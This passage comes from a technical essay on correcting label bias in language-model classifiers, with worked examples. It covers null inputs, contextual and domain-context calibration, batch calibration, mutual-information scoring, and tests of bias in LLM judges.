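Adjusting for the true base rate can improve accuracy a lot. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on balanced artificial data and tested it where only 10% of cases were positive. Using the true base rate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. They also estimated the base rate from unlabelled cases by correcting the scores with a guess, averaging the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeating. Accuracy with this estimate was 93.6%. On real diabetes data with 20% positives, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3% with an estimated base rate and to 78.3% with the true one.

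When the base rate had not changed, the estimated correction lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. The paper therefore recommends using a statistical test to check whether the base rate has changed before applying the correction. In ten repetitions at each of nine base rates, the test detected every change and raised no false alarms.

All of this assumes that the proportions of the classes have changed but the cases within each class have not, and that the classifier's probabilities are reasonably accurate. A language model's null reading may be unrelated to any real base rate. In that case, removing it is right, but the user still has to add the base rate that applies.

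Subtraction alone is correct for one common goal, minimising the balanced error. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, studied classifiers for data in which some labels are very rare. If 90% of cases are negative, always answering "negative" is 90% accurate but useless, so they measured the balanced error instead, which is the error rate within each class, averaged over the classes. To minimise it, a classifier should subtract the logarithm of each label's base rate from that label's logit and choose the label with the highest result.

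They also multiply the log base rate by an adjustable strength, because neural networks' probabilities are often overconfident or underconfident. They show why the correction has to be a subtraction. Some earlier methods divided each logit by the label's base rate, but dividing by a positive number can't change a logit's sign, so a rare label with a negative logit could never beat a label with a positive one.

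### A worked example with rare positives

Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages to a help desk are urgent. Each message has a measurement e, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for urgent messages and −1 for the rest. The log-likelihood ratio for urgency is then 2e. The prior log-odds are log(0.1 / 0.9), or about −2.2, so a model that applies Bayes' rule gives each message log-odds of 2e − 2.2. Given a null input, the model outputs a 10% probability of urgency, which is the true base rate.

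This model labels a message urgent when e is above 1.1. Subtracting the null reading leaves only 2e, and the cut-off drops to zero.

| | Original model | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages found | 46 | 84 |
| Urgent messages missed | 54 | 16 |
| False alarms | 16 | 143 |
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 84.1% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are right) | 74% | 37% |
| Recall (share of urgent messages found) | 46% | 84% |
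| Balanced error | 27.9% | 15.9% |

The subtraction finds 38 more urgent messages and raises 127 more false alarms, or about 3.3 for each extra urgent message. A help desk is better off with the subtraction if missing an urgent message is more than 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The new cut-off is the best possible when a miss is exactly nine times as bad, because it flags every message with at least a 10% chance of being urgent. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the subtraction makes the results worse overall.

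The effect of subtraction on accuracy also depends on the share of urgent messages in the data. On a test set with equal numbers of urgent and ordinary messages, the original model's accuracy would be 72.1%, while the corrected model's would stay at 84.1%. As the share of urgent messages rises from zero, the original model's accuracy falls in a straight line and meets the corrected model's at a share of about 27%. A user who wants accuracy and knows only that the true share is well below 27% would therefore do better not to subtract the null response.

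At 27%, both versions get 84.1%, but a model that uses the correct base rate would get 86.8%. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove a general version of this for systems that answer from both a retrieved document and the model's own memory. As the share of reliable documents changes, the score of any fixed rule follows a straight line. The score of the best rule that uses the share follows a curve that never falls below any of those lines. They also point out that no single input can reveal this share, because it depends on where the system is in use. A null input can't reveal the base rate for the same reason.

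Replacing the null reading with a batch average lowers accuracy further in this example, to 61.8%. Most messages are ordinary, so the average evidence is −1.6 and the average log-odds is −3.8. Subtracting the average log-odds removes the base rate from the model's prior and shifts the scores another 1.6 toward "urgent".

### What a fixed subtraction can't change

The help desk's model still had all its information after the subtraction, and this is true of any fixed subtraction with two labels. Let c be the number subtracted from every log-odds, so that

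s′(x) = s(x) − c

Subtracting the null-input score c from every score preserves the ranking of inputs, because the difference between any two scores stays the same: s′(x) − s′(y) = s(x) − s(y). Adding c back restores the original scores. The corrected score is above zero exactly when s(x) is above c, so the only effect on the labels is to move the threshold from zero to c.

A fixed subtraction can still produce bad labels. Users can correct them by choosing another threshold, but only if they kept the scores as well as the labels.

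The proof also implies that if a model ranks good and bad reviews poorly, no fixed subtraction will help it tell them apart. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* measured how well GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ranked film reviews. It used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good review scores above a randomly chosen bad one. AUROC typically exceeded 0.95 and barely changed with the examples in the prompt. The average F1 score, which depends on the labels the model assigns, hardly reached 0.8. Moving the threshold between the two labels could close much of that gap.

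AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the paper slightly overstates its case when it treats the high AUROC as strong evidence that only the model's prior is wrong. A model that gave all its evidence twice the correct weight would have the same AUROC, but its probabilities would still be wrong after the best possible subtraction.

With three or more labels, a fixed subtraction still preserves the ranking of inputs by the log-odds of any two labels, and adding the offsets back still reverses the correction. But the ranking by a single label's probability can change. Suppose the correction divides label C's probability by five before rescaling. An input scored as 45% A, 5% B and 50% C rises to 75% A. Another scored as 50% A and 50% B stays at 50% A, so the two inputs swap places when ranked by A's probability.

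### When the reference changes with each input

Per-input subtraction has no such guarantee. Suppose the reference for input x contains the offset and also a fraction a(x) of the signal. Subtracting it leaves

s(x) − reference(x) = [1 − a(x)] g(x)

If the reference contains part of the input's signal, subtraction removes that part too, just as self-subtraction dims planets in astronomers' images. If the fraction removed is below 100% and the same for every input, the ranking and the labels survive, and only the model's confidence falls. Fractions that vary between inputs do more harm because they can change the ranking. A review with a signal of 2.0 drops to 0.2 if its reference contains 90% of the signal, and it then ranks below a review with a signal of 0.5 whose reference contains none. If a reference contains more than 100% of the signal, the label flips.

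A user who has only the corrected scores can't undo the subtraction. With an offset of 0.5, one review might have scored 2.5 with a reference of 2.3, and another 0.7 with a reference of 0.5. Both have a corrected score of 0.2. To recover the original scores, the user must have saved the reference for every input.

Guo and Yuan compared their per-input subtraction with subtracting a fixed null reading. The per-input method subtracted the log-odds that the same query received without any labelled examples, which include much of the model's information about the query. It rebalanced 4 of 45 cases in which the model had nearly stopped distinguishing between queries, and unbalanced 5 of 41 healthy ones. Subtracting the fixed null reading rebalanced 16 of the 45 and unbalanced 2 of the 41.

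Even so, a per-input reference can be useful when the user wants to remove something that changes with the input. In *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models answering survey questions in the role of a particular kind of person leaned toward kind and socially approved answers. To correct this, they asked each question again with a neutral persona and divided the first set of answer probabilities by the second set raised to a power between 0 and 1. On the log-odds scale, the power is the fraction of the neutral response that is subtracted. For Qwen3-32B, a power of about 0.5 brought all six categories of bias close to the human baseline, but a power of 1 pushed several below it.

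The overshoot makes sense if the neutral answers contain real information about public opinion. Suppose 90% of people agree with a statement, and the model's estimate is 95% with or without the persona. Full subtraction gives 50%, which erases the consensus along with the bias. Half strength gives 81%, and getting to 90% would take a strength of about 25%. The best strength varies by question, and finding it requires some human answers for comparison.

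A changing prompt is another reason to recompute the reference. Some systems choose new labelled examples for each query, which changes the offset. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that a single estimate misses this variation, while a separate one for every query can take too much computation. If the system picks examples that resemble the query, their labels are evidence about its answer. The response to a null input placed among them will reflect some of that evidence, so subtracting that response risks removing signal.

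*Zero-MELO* (2026) compares a blank image with a reference derived from the input, for models that recognise small gestures. The blank measures the model's preference for certain label words, and the input-derived reference measures the pull of the scene's general appearance. Among the errors that subtracting the blank corrected, the blank had favoured the wrong label by 1.21 on average, and the input-derived reference added no further pull toward it (−0.14). A fixed reference was enough for those errors, and one derived from the input would only have added risk.

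Removing a direction from a model's activations is also a per-input subtraction. If h is the list of activations and u is a direction of length 1, the operation is

h′ = h − (h · u) u

where h · u measures how far h extends along u. The amount removed is different for each input, and afterwards every input has a value of zero in that direction. If u points along the first axis, the activations (3, 1) and (−3, 1) both become (0, 1). Later layers can't tell the two inputs apart unless another part of the network carries the same information.

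Subtracting a fixed steering vector is reversible. Subtracting (2, 0) from the activations (3, 1) and (−3, 1) gives (1, 1) and (−5, 1), and adding (2, 0) back restores them. But the threshold proof does not extend to the model's final answer, because the layers that follow are not linear. The same change in activations can shift the log-odds by different amounts for different inputs, and even change the inputs' ranking.

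As with the speckle patterns, the loss depends on how much the removed direction overlaps with the signal. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, 80% of the signal's length remains, because √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. If the two directions coincide, none of the signal remains.

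## Choosing the null input

Whether a correction removes bias or signal depends largely on what the user puts in place of the real input. Zhao and colleagues averaged the label probabilities from three strings: "N/A", an empty string, and "[MASK]", which some models use to mark a gap in a text. They chose this set because it worked best on a news-topic dataset, then reused it for all the others. Bhatt and Ivanova still used the same three strings when they compared correction methods in 2026.

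The rest of the prompt should stay the same when the null input is substituted, and if the prompt changes, the response to the null input should be measured again. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tests models with the list of labels in both natural and reversed order, and measures the null response separately for each.

Like laboratory blanks, null inputs differ in how much of the real thing they reproduce:

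| Null input | What it shares with a real input | Closest laboratory blank |
|---|---|---|
| Answer slot alone, with no examples | Label words | Reagent blank |
| "N/A" or an empty string in the full prompt | Instructions and examples | Procedural blank, with water as the sample |
| Random English words | Instructions, examples and length | Procedural blank with the right volume of water |
| Generated sentences with no meaning | Instructions, examples and grammar | Clean matrix of a different kind |
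| Random words from the task's own texts | Instructions, examples, length and vocabulary | Artificial matrix, such as imitation seawater |
| Real input with one part missing | Everything except that part | Matrix blank |

In general, the null inputs lower in the table look more like real inputs, but it is harder to be sure they contain no signal.

### Short strings are not neutral

After correction with "N/A", GPT-J was biased toward the label Positive, and Fei and colleagues traced this bias to the string itself. The bias grew when they repeated "N/A" more times, but the same number of random English words produced no bias. Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word also improved GPT-J's overall performance on their 24 datasets.

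Newer models also respond to nearly empty prompts in distinctive ways. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave models minimal prompts with no topic and let them write freely. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time. Llama produced literary text most often, at 9.1%, and Qwen often wrote multiple-choice questions.

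If a habit like this appears only when the prompt contains nothing to write about, it is part of the mismatch, not the offset.

Gibberish is not reliably neutral either. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) added gibberish or false mathematical statements to moral dilemmas that varied people's age, gender or wealth. DeepSeek V3.2's choices did not shift significantly on any of the three, while GPT-5.2's shifted only on wealth, even though the model reasoned before answering. This is only indirect evidence about null inputs, because the gibberish was added to a real question instead of replacing it. Still, it suggests that a string can be neutral for one model and one question but not for another.

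### Random words from the task's own texts

"N/A" also misses bias that comes from the subject matter. Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias, in which a task's vocabulary pushes the model toward one label regardless of what the individual text means. In their example, words from the hate-speech dataset, arranged in random order, led GPT-J to give "hate" a probability of 0.95.

They measure the effect by comparing the model's label probabilities for random English words with those for random words from the task:

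domain-label bias = ½ Σ | P(label | English words) − P(label | task words) |

The sum runs over the labels, and the result lies between 0 and 1. In the hate-speech example, each label's probability moves by about 0.45, so the bias is about 0.45. Across the 24 datasets, the bias was largest for detection tasks such as hate speech and smallest for tasks about whether one text follows from another. It was small for film reviews and larger for financial statements and poems.

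To correct for this, Fei and colleagues proposed domain-context calibration, which works as follows:

1. Collect unlabelled texts from the task and pool all their words.
2. Calculate the average length of the texts, and draw that many words at random from the pool.
3. Put the random words where the real input would go, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and record the label probabilities.
4. Repeat this with new random words until there are 20 random texts, and average the probabilities.
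5. Divide each real input's label probabilities by these averages and choose the label with the highest result.

Shuffling destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary. In tests on four datasets, 20 random texts were enough for a stable estimate of the bias, and 50 unlabelled texts supplied enough words to build them. When Fei and colleagues tested the longest and shortest tenth of the texts separately, the correction worked better with random texts similar in length to the inputs.

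The choice of null input can determine whether the correction helps. On three tweet datasets, with no labelled examples in the prompt, GPT-J's average F1 score was 56.0 without a correction. Correcting with "N/A" lowered it to 30.9, and correcting with random words from the task raised it to 65.9.

But the words in the pool still carry some signal. If most of a help desk's messages are ordinary, most of the words in the pool come from ordinary messages, so the null reading may partly reflect the true base rate.

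Eurachem advises eliminating a bias before correcting for it, which suggests changing the label names as another option. Fei and colleagues tried this on the hate-speech dataset. With the labels "X" and "Y", random English words and random task words worked about equally well as null inputs, so the domain no longer biased GPT-J toward one label. However, "neutral" and "hate" gave the best results once the correction had removed the bias. Meaningful labels evidently help the model with the task as well as biasing it.

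### Sentences written to mean nothing

Random words are not grammatical, so a model may respond to them differently than it does to normal text. He, Long and Roy (2024), in *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, used GPT-4 to generate meaningless symbols, words, phrases and sentences. They requested 500 at a time and dropped duplicates until they had 1,000.

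They then used BERT, an older model that can estimate how likely one sentence is to follow another, to check how well each null input fitted the prompt. BERT scored how naturally an answer beginning "It is about" would follow each input. "This is an example sentence." scored 0.9996, while "123abc" scored 0.027. For most tasks they kept the 800 highest-scoring inputs. With no labelled examples in the prompt, this selection raised accuracy by 0.2 to 2.2 points on four of five datasets and lowered it by 0.3 points on the fifth.

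He and colleagues adjusted the model instead of correcting its outputs. Their main tests used RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters. They gave it a batch of 32 null inputs and measured how far its label probabilities were from equal, both for each input and for the batch average. To shrink the gap, they slightly changed only the model's bias parameters. These are constants that the network adds at each layer, and they make up about 0.1% of its parameters.

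When no labelled data were available, training stopped after a single batch. Performance usually rose over the first few batches and then became worse and less stable. If training continued long enough, the model would give every label the same probability for every input, real or null, and the correction would have removed all the signal.

With no labelled examples in the prompt, changing the model raised the average score on eight datasets from 44.3 to 54.0, while correcting the outputs raised it to 51.1. Some of the gain from changing the model may come from having more and better null inputs, because that method used a varied set of generated inputs while the output correction used hand-written strings about the task.

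The target of equal shares is also open to question. One task was to rate film reviews as terrible, bad, okay, good or great. The method trains the model to give each label 20% on a null input, though a sentence with no opinion might reasonably be rated "okay". He and colleagues reply that null is not the same as neutral. They ran their null inputs and a set of neutral film reviews through a sentiment model and found clearly different internal representations for the two groups. This difference doesn't show that 20% each is the right target. Some of the null inputs may also express sentiment. For example, "A message without purpose.", which scored 0.998 for fit, could pass for a complaint.

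### Tasks with two texts

Null inputs are harder to find when the model has to compare two texts. If both slots contain "N/A", the texts match, which is a reason to answer "entailment". Random words avoid exact matches, but *Batch Calibration* found that they fail too. When Google's PaLM 2 had to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, its predictions still leaned toward "entailment" after correction with random words from the task. The paper suggests that random words in the two slots may form accidental relationships.

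*Task Calibration* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared null inputs on 13 datasets of paired texts. With Mistral-7B, the three standard strings gave better results than random task words on seven datasets and worse on four. With Llama-2-7B, the random words were better on ten and worse on two. So the advantage that Fei and colleagues found for random words does not hold for every model and task.

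Li and colleagues' own method uses real inputs with one part missing. In an entailment task, the model reads a premise, which it should accept as true, and decides whether a hypothesis follows from it. They run the model three times, with both texts, with the premise alone and with the hypothesis alone, and give each label y the score

score(y) = P(y | both) × log [ P(y | both)² / ( P(y | premise) × P(y | hypothesis) ) ]

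The logarithm in task calibration equals twice the log-probability of the label given both texts, minus the label's log-probabilities given each text alone. The subtraction is therefore computed separately for each input.

Suppose the model gives "entailment" a probability of 60% with both texts, 50% with the premise alone and 80% with the hypothesis alone. "Entailment" then scores 0.6 × log(0.36 / 0.40), or −0.06, and "not entailment" scores 0.4 × log(0.16 / 0.10), or 0.19, so the answer changes to "not entailment". That seems right, since the model already gave "entailment" a high probability from the hypothesis alone, and adding the premise lowered it.

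An input with one part missing has a fairly clear right answer, unlike "N/A" in a film-review prompt. A hypothesis does not follow from a missing premise, so the model should answer "not entailment". Mistral-7B often did not. On SciTail, a dataset of science questions, more than 90% of the wrong answers it gave when shown both texts matched the answers it gave when shown only the hypothesis.

Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the model relies too heavily on one of the texts. But with only two labels, a constant bias toward "entailment" would produce much the same pattern. If most of the model's mistakes are false "entailment" answers, and it also answers "entailment" when given most hypotheses alone, those mistakes will tend to match its hypothesis-only answers whether or not it used the hypothesis.

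The formula can also introduce errors when the model gets the partial inputs right. Suppose the model gives "not entailment" 90% for each text alone and, correctly, 70% for both together. "Not entailment" then scores 0.7 × log(0.49 / 0.81), or −0.35, while "entailment" scores 0.3 × log(0.09 / 0.01), or 0.66. The correction makes a right answer wrong because it treats the model's justified confidence in "not entailment" as bias. Task calibration improved results on all 13 datasets for each of the three models Li and colleagues tested, so this may be rare with models that handle partial inputs badly. A user with a better model should check its answers to partial inputs before dividing by their probabilities.

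### Null inputs with a known right answer

A user who chooses "N/A" as the null input has to assume that equal probabilities are correct, but some tasks allow a null input whose right answer is known. For example, many developers use a language model as a judge that reads two answers to a question and picks the better one. If the null input is a pair of identical answers, the judge should declare a tie.

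Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 102 questions in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. They borrowed the term "dark current" for a judge's preference between identical answers. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B declared a tie every time, under both a neutral instruction and a stricter one that made ties easier. In a repeat of the test, gpt-oss-120b picked a winner twice under the neutral instruction and never under the stricter one.

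With zero failures in 102 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.9%, at 95% confidence. With two failures, the limit is 6.0%. A larger run with Qwen3.5-35B had no failures in 485 questions, which lowers the limit to 0.6%.

The test gave further evidence against empty strings in an earlier experiment. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie for all 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers, but it picked a winner for all 40 pairs of empty answers and all 40 pairs that contained only spaces. A null reading from empty answers would have shown a strong bias that did not appear with identical real text. Pooling the three groups would have given a failure rate of 67%, hiding the difference between 0% for ordinary answers and 100% for the other two groups.

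A null input made of two identical answers carries no signal about which answer is better, but it may not share the offset of real inputs. Usami and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same requirements, and showed each pair in both orders. In 58 pairs, the model chose the same position both times, so it was choosing by position. The model had shown no sign of this with identical pairs, perhaps because exact duplicates are easy to recognise.

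A judge can also pass the test on identical pairs by declaring too many ties. Qwen2.5-32B scored perfectly on identical pairs under both the neutral and the strict instructions. When the two answers differed, it picked the better one 82% of the time under the neutral instruction and declared one tie in 204 comparisons. Under the strict instruction, it picked the better one only 59% of the time and declared 67 ties.

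Identical pairs cannot reveal a preference for anything the two answers have in common. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on 50 identical pairs. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second, and it never exceeded 0.04 in either direction. Soumik then gave the judges pairs with the same content, with one answer in plain prose and the other with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The preference for Markdown ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 on the same kind of scale.

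However, treating these formatted pairs as ties is again an assumption. When two people compared 30 of the pairs, they preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Most of the judges' preference therefore looks like bias, but some of it may reflect a small, real advantage in readability. A correction that forced the judges to 50% could remove that part of the preference too.

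### The same problem in feature attribution

Researchers who try to explain a model's output have met a similar difficulty. Feature attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input, such as each pixel in a photograph, contributed to the output. One of them, integrated gradients, compares the photograph with a reference image that represents missing information. The importance of pixel i is

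importance = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient

where xᵢ is the pixel's value in the photograph and x′ᵢ is its value in the reference. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to that pixel, averaged along a straight path from the reference to the photograph.

A common reference is a black image. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that every black pixel in a photograph then has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so its importance is zero however the model uses it. In a photograph of a killer whale, the method does not highlight the black parts of the whale. The article also gives the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so zero is a poor way to represent a missing value.

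Null inputs for language models have the same weakness. If a customer's actual comment is "N/A", a correction based on "N/A" will always give it equal label probabilities, even if people who write "N/A" are usually dissatisfied.

The article considers several alternatives to a black image, including blurred copies, random noise and averages over many training images. It finds no single best reference, because each is based on a different assumption about what "missing" means. The references are also hard to compare. One test removes the pixels that a method ranks as most important and measures how much the model's score falls. The blurred reference did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, partly because both treat blurred pixels as missing.

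After correction with "N/A", the probabilities for "N/A" are equal by construction, so they provide no evidence that the correction worked. Testing with a different null input is more informative, and testing with labelled real inputs is better still.

### A procedure for choosing

No null input is best for every task, so a user should try several and see whether they agree:

1. Decide what the right answer to a null input would be, and why. If the task allows an input with a known right answer, such as two identical answers for a judge, include it.
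2. Keep the instructions, label names, labelled examples and formatting exactly as they are for real inputs. Replace only the content, match the usual length where possible, and take new readings whenever the prompt changes.
3. Use null inputs of different kinds, since similar ones may share the same error. For a single text, these could be "N/A", random English words and random words from the task. For paired texts, avoid putting the same string in both slots, unless the task is one where a match has a known right answer.
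4. Convert each reading to log-odds and report all of them, along with their average and spread.
5. Correct the real inputs with each null reading separately, and report how many labels depend on the choice.

Suppose three null inputs give log-odds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for Positive. Their average is 0.5 and their variance is 0.01, so they agree well, although they could still share a mismatch. If the log-odds were instead −0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, their average would be 0.4 and their variance 0.31. The variance of the average would be a third of that, or about 0.10. Subtracting this from the squared average of 0.16 leaves an estimate of 0.06 for the squared offset. By this estimate, the correction would add more error (0.10) than it removes (0.06).

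In the second case, the lowest and highest readings correspond to Positive probabilities of 45% and 71%. Any review that the model originally scored between those values becomes Positive with one null input and Negative with another. If a third of the reviews fall in that range, a third of the labels depend on the choice of null input.

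## Correcting label probabilities step by step

Once a user has chosen the null inputs, the correction itself takes only a few lines of code. Contextual calibration, as Zhao and colleagues set it out, starts from a fixed prompt that ends with a slot for the input:

1. Put each of the three null strings into the slot in turn, and leave the instructions and labelled examples as they are.
2. Record each label's probability, and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one.
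3. Average the three results for each label.
4. Put a real input into the slot, and divide each label's probability by that label's average.
5. Choose the label with the largest quotient.

The first three steps happen once per prompt, so labelling 1,000 reviews takes 1,003 runs of the model.

The film-review prompt gives 61.8% Positive on a null input. Suppose the model scores a real review as 60% Positive. Dividing each label's probability by its null probability gives 0.600 / 0.618 = 0.971 for Positive and 0.400 / 0.382 = 1.047 for Negative. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 48.1% Positive, so the answer changes to Negative. In log-odds, the same correction subtracts the null value, giving 0.405 − 0.481 = −0.076.

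Step 3 averages probabilities, and averaging log-odds instead would give a slightly different reference. Null readings of 90%, 60% and 30% average 60%, but the average of their log-odds corresponds to 64%. The gap is small unless the readings vary widely, and such variation is a bigger problem than the choice of average.

### Dividing or subtracting

Zhao and colleagues also tried subtracting the null probabilities without taking logarithms. Division gave higher accuracy than subtraction when the model chose among labels, but lower accuracy when it generated text.

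With two labels whose probabilities sum to one, the two forms always give the same label, because both give Positive exactly when the review's probability of Positive is above the null reading. In the example above, subtraction yields −0.018 for Positive and +0.018 for Negative, so the label is again Negative.

Division and subtraction can choose different labels if the user skips the rescaling, because the label words then share the total probability with every other word the model might produce. *Batch Calibration* illustrates the difference on a graph with one label's probability along each axis, where the uncorrected boundary between the labels is a diagonal line. Division rotates that line around the origin, while subtraction slides it sideways. Both new lines pass through the point for the null input, so they are close together near that point and further apart away from it. Suppose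 the null input gives Positive 40% and Negative 20%, and a review gives them 9% and 3%. The odds for Positive have risen from 2:1 to 3:1, so division chooses Positive (0.225 against 0.15). Subtraction chooses Negative (−0.17 against −0.31), because Positive's probability fell by more percentage points.

For generated answers, Zhao and colleagues corrected only the first token, because GPT-3's later tokens on their tasks were nearly certain once the first was chosen. The "labels" here are all 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary, and most have tiny probabilities, which probably explains why division did worse than subtraction. Suppose the question is where someone was born. With a null input, the model gives "the" a probability of 20%, "Paris" 0.1% and some stray token 0.0001%. With the real question, it gives them 15%, 40% and 0.1%. Dividing the second set by the first gives scores of 0.75,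 400 and 1,000, so the stray token scores highest. Subtracting the first set from the second gives −0.05, 0.399 and 0.001, so the answer is "Paris".

### The 2021 results

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets. The table shows accuracy before and after correction for nine of them, using the largest version of GPT-3 they tried on each (175 billion parameters, or 13 billion for the last two rows).

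| Task | No examples in the prompt | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| News topics, 4 classes (AGNews) | 43.9 → 73.9 | 79.1 → 84.3 |
| Question types, 6 classes (TREC) | 47.4 → 57.4 | 45.6 → 66.9 |
| Encyclopedia topics, 14 classes (DBPedia) | 22.0 → 59.7 | 82.3 → 86.9 |
| Film reviews, 2 classes (SST-2) | 71.6 → 75.8 | 95.6 → 95.3 |
| Entailment, 3 classes (CB) | 30.4 → 48.2 | 59.6 → 65.0 |
| Entailment, 2 classes (RTE) | 57.8 → 57.8 | 66.2 → 65.5 |
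| Fact recall (LAMA) | 23.5 → 30.1 | 63.8 → 63.6 |
| Finding a director's name in a sentence | 36.3 → 38.7 | 77.8 → 77.8 |
| Finding a departure day in a sentence | 4.0 → 5.0 | 98.8 → 98.8 |

The paper's stated maximum gain is 30 points, which matches the news task, but accuracy on encyclopedia topics rose by 37.7 points. Across both model sizes and all four prompt lengths for every dataset, accuracy rose in 75 of 88 comparisons and fell in 9, by at most 2.4 points. The method helped most where the model's initial accuracy was low, and did little once the prompt had enough examples for high accuracy.

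The correction also made results depend less on which examples the prompt contained. With four examples, the standard deviation of accuracy on news topics fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. On the same task, division factors taken from the response to the null input did nearly as well as the best ones found using labelled validation data.

Some of the accuracy losses were much larger for the older GPT-2. With no examples in the prompt, correction lowered its accuracy on encyclopedia topics from 64.3% to 58.3%, and on the three-way entailment test from 44.6% to 17.9%, far below chance. All of these figures are for models from 2019 and 2020.

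### Mutual-information scoring

Contextual calibration suits tasks where every input has the same labels. In many multiple-choice tests, each question comes with its own answers, and evaluators often score a model by the probability it gives to the full text of each answer. The offset then depends on the answer's wording, since a common phrase gets a higher probability than a rare one whatever the question.

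OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 corrected for this on three sets of exam-style questions. It divided each answer's probability after the question by its probability after the bare prompt "A:", which on a log scale is

score(answer) = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | "A:")

This difference is the pointwise mutual information between question and answer, which measures how much more likely the answer is with the question than without it. By Bayes' rule, ranking answers by this difference is the same as ranking them by the probability of the question given each answer, so the method treats all the listed answers as equally likely in advance.

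In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) argued that the correction matters because different wordings of the same idea compete for probability. In one test question, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the right option is "whirlpool bath". A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, and much of it goes to "bathtub", which isn't one of the options. A wrong option such as "cup" can then get a higher probability than the right one just because it is a common word.

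They also changed the reference by putting a short phrase from the task before the answer. Language models are not trained to estimate how likely a short answer is with nothing before it, and these estimates varied wildly. For questions about causes, such as why a bar closed, the phrase was "because". For the bath question, it was "? the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.1% after the question and 0.001% after the phrase, while "cup" has 1% and 0.5%. The question makes "whirlpool bath" 100 times as likely but "cup" only twice as likely, so the method chooses "whirlpool bath", which is correct.

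With no examples in the prompt, this score was the best or tied for best on 62% to 87% of the datasets, depending on the size of the GPT-2 or GPT-3 model. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 33.2% to 58.0%.

The evidence that competition between wordings causes the problem is weaker. Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions so that the model scored the same text under each option, which removes the competition. If competition had been making the raw probabilities less accurate, accuracy should have risen on the reversed questions. It rose in only four of eight models, and it fell slightly for the largest GPT-3, from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed questions are also less natural, which may hide some of the benefit.

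Where the score failed, the subtraction removed useful information. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the right continuation of a passage, the score lowered the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%. Many of the wrong continuations there are on topic but odd in themselves, so a continuation's own plausibility helps identify the right one, and dividing by it removes that help. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. Holtzman and colleagues found that many of its right answers are stock phrases, which a model would rate as likely even without the question.

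One of their baselines ignores the question and picks whichever answer the short phrase makes most likely. On a test with fixed labels, that means giving the same answer every time. This baseline scored 8.9% on the three-way entailment test, so the label it picked is correct for only about 9% of the questions. Contextual calibration treats all three labels as equally common, which may partly explain GPT-2's collapse on the same dataset.

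### Where evaluation standards use it

Mutual-information scoring is still one option among several. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) is a standard from the Allen Institute for AI for evaluating language models before instruction tuning. When a model has to score full answers, the standard uses mutual information for ARC-Challenge (the harder school science questions), CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. It divides the log-probability by the number of characters in the answer for HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and three other tests, and makes no adjustment for BoolQ and WinoGrande.

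Gu and colleagues tested four scoring rules on 15 models to choose which to use. Mutual information was best for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, 10 on ARC-Challenge and 8 on CommonsenseQA. The reference prompt is just "Answer:", which is closer to GPT-3's version than to a phrase written for each task. *Dual-objective Language Models (2025)* applied the same scoring to the same three tests.

Stronger models can answer with a letter when the prompt lists the options. On ARC-Challenge, the standard then uses the letters' probabilities without correction. Answering by letter avoids the problem of wording, but the model may favour certain letters.

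### References built from real inputs

Batch calibration replaces the null reading with each label's average score over a batch of real, unlabelled inputs. The user has to run those inputs anyway, so the method requires no extra calls. If inputs arrive over time, the user can update a running average with each new batch, although early inputs get a rougher correction than later ones.

In *Batch Calibration*, about 10 unlabelled inputs were enough for good results. A batch that small is unlikely to be safe when one label is rare. If 10% of a help desk's messages are urgent, about 35% of batches of 10 will contain no urgent messages.

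Bhatt and Ivanova avoid this in their method, RBCorr, by drawing a calibration set with equal numbers of questions for each right answer. They average each option's log-probability over the set and subtract that average from the option's score on questions outside the set. They tried sets of 20 to 1,000 questions and found little benefit beyond 100. The method uses the right answers only to balance the set.

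In the earlier help-desk example, the log-odds averaged −3.8 over the real mix of messages. Over a balanced set, the evidence cancels and the average is −2.2, the same as the null reading. Averaging over a balanced set therefore gives the offset, and nobody has to decide what a neutral message looks like. This requires the evidence to be about equally strong in urgent and ordinary messages. If urgent messages were obvious and ordinary ones ambiguous, the average would be too high.

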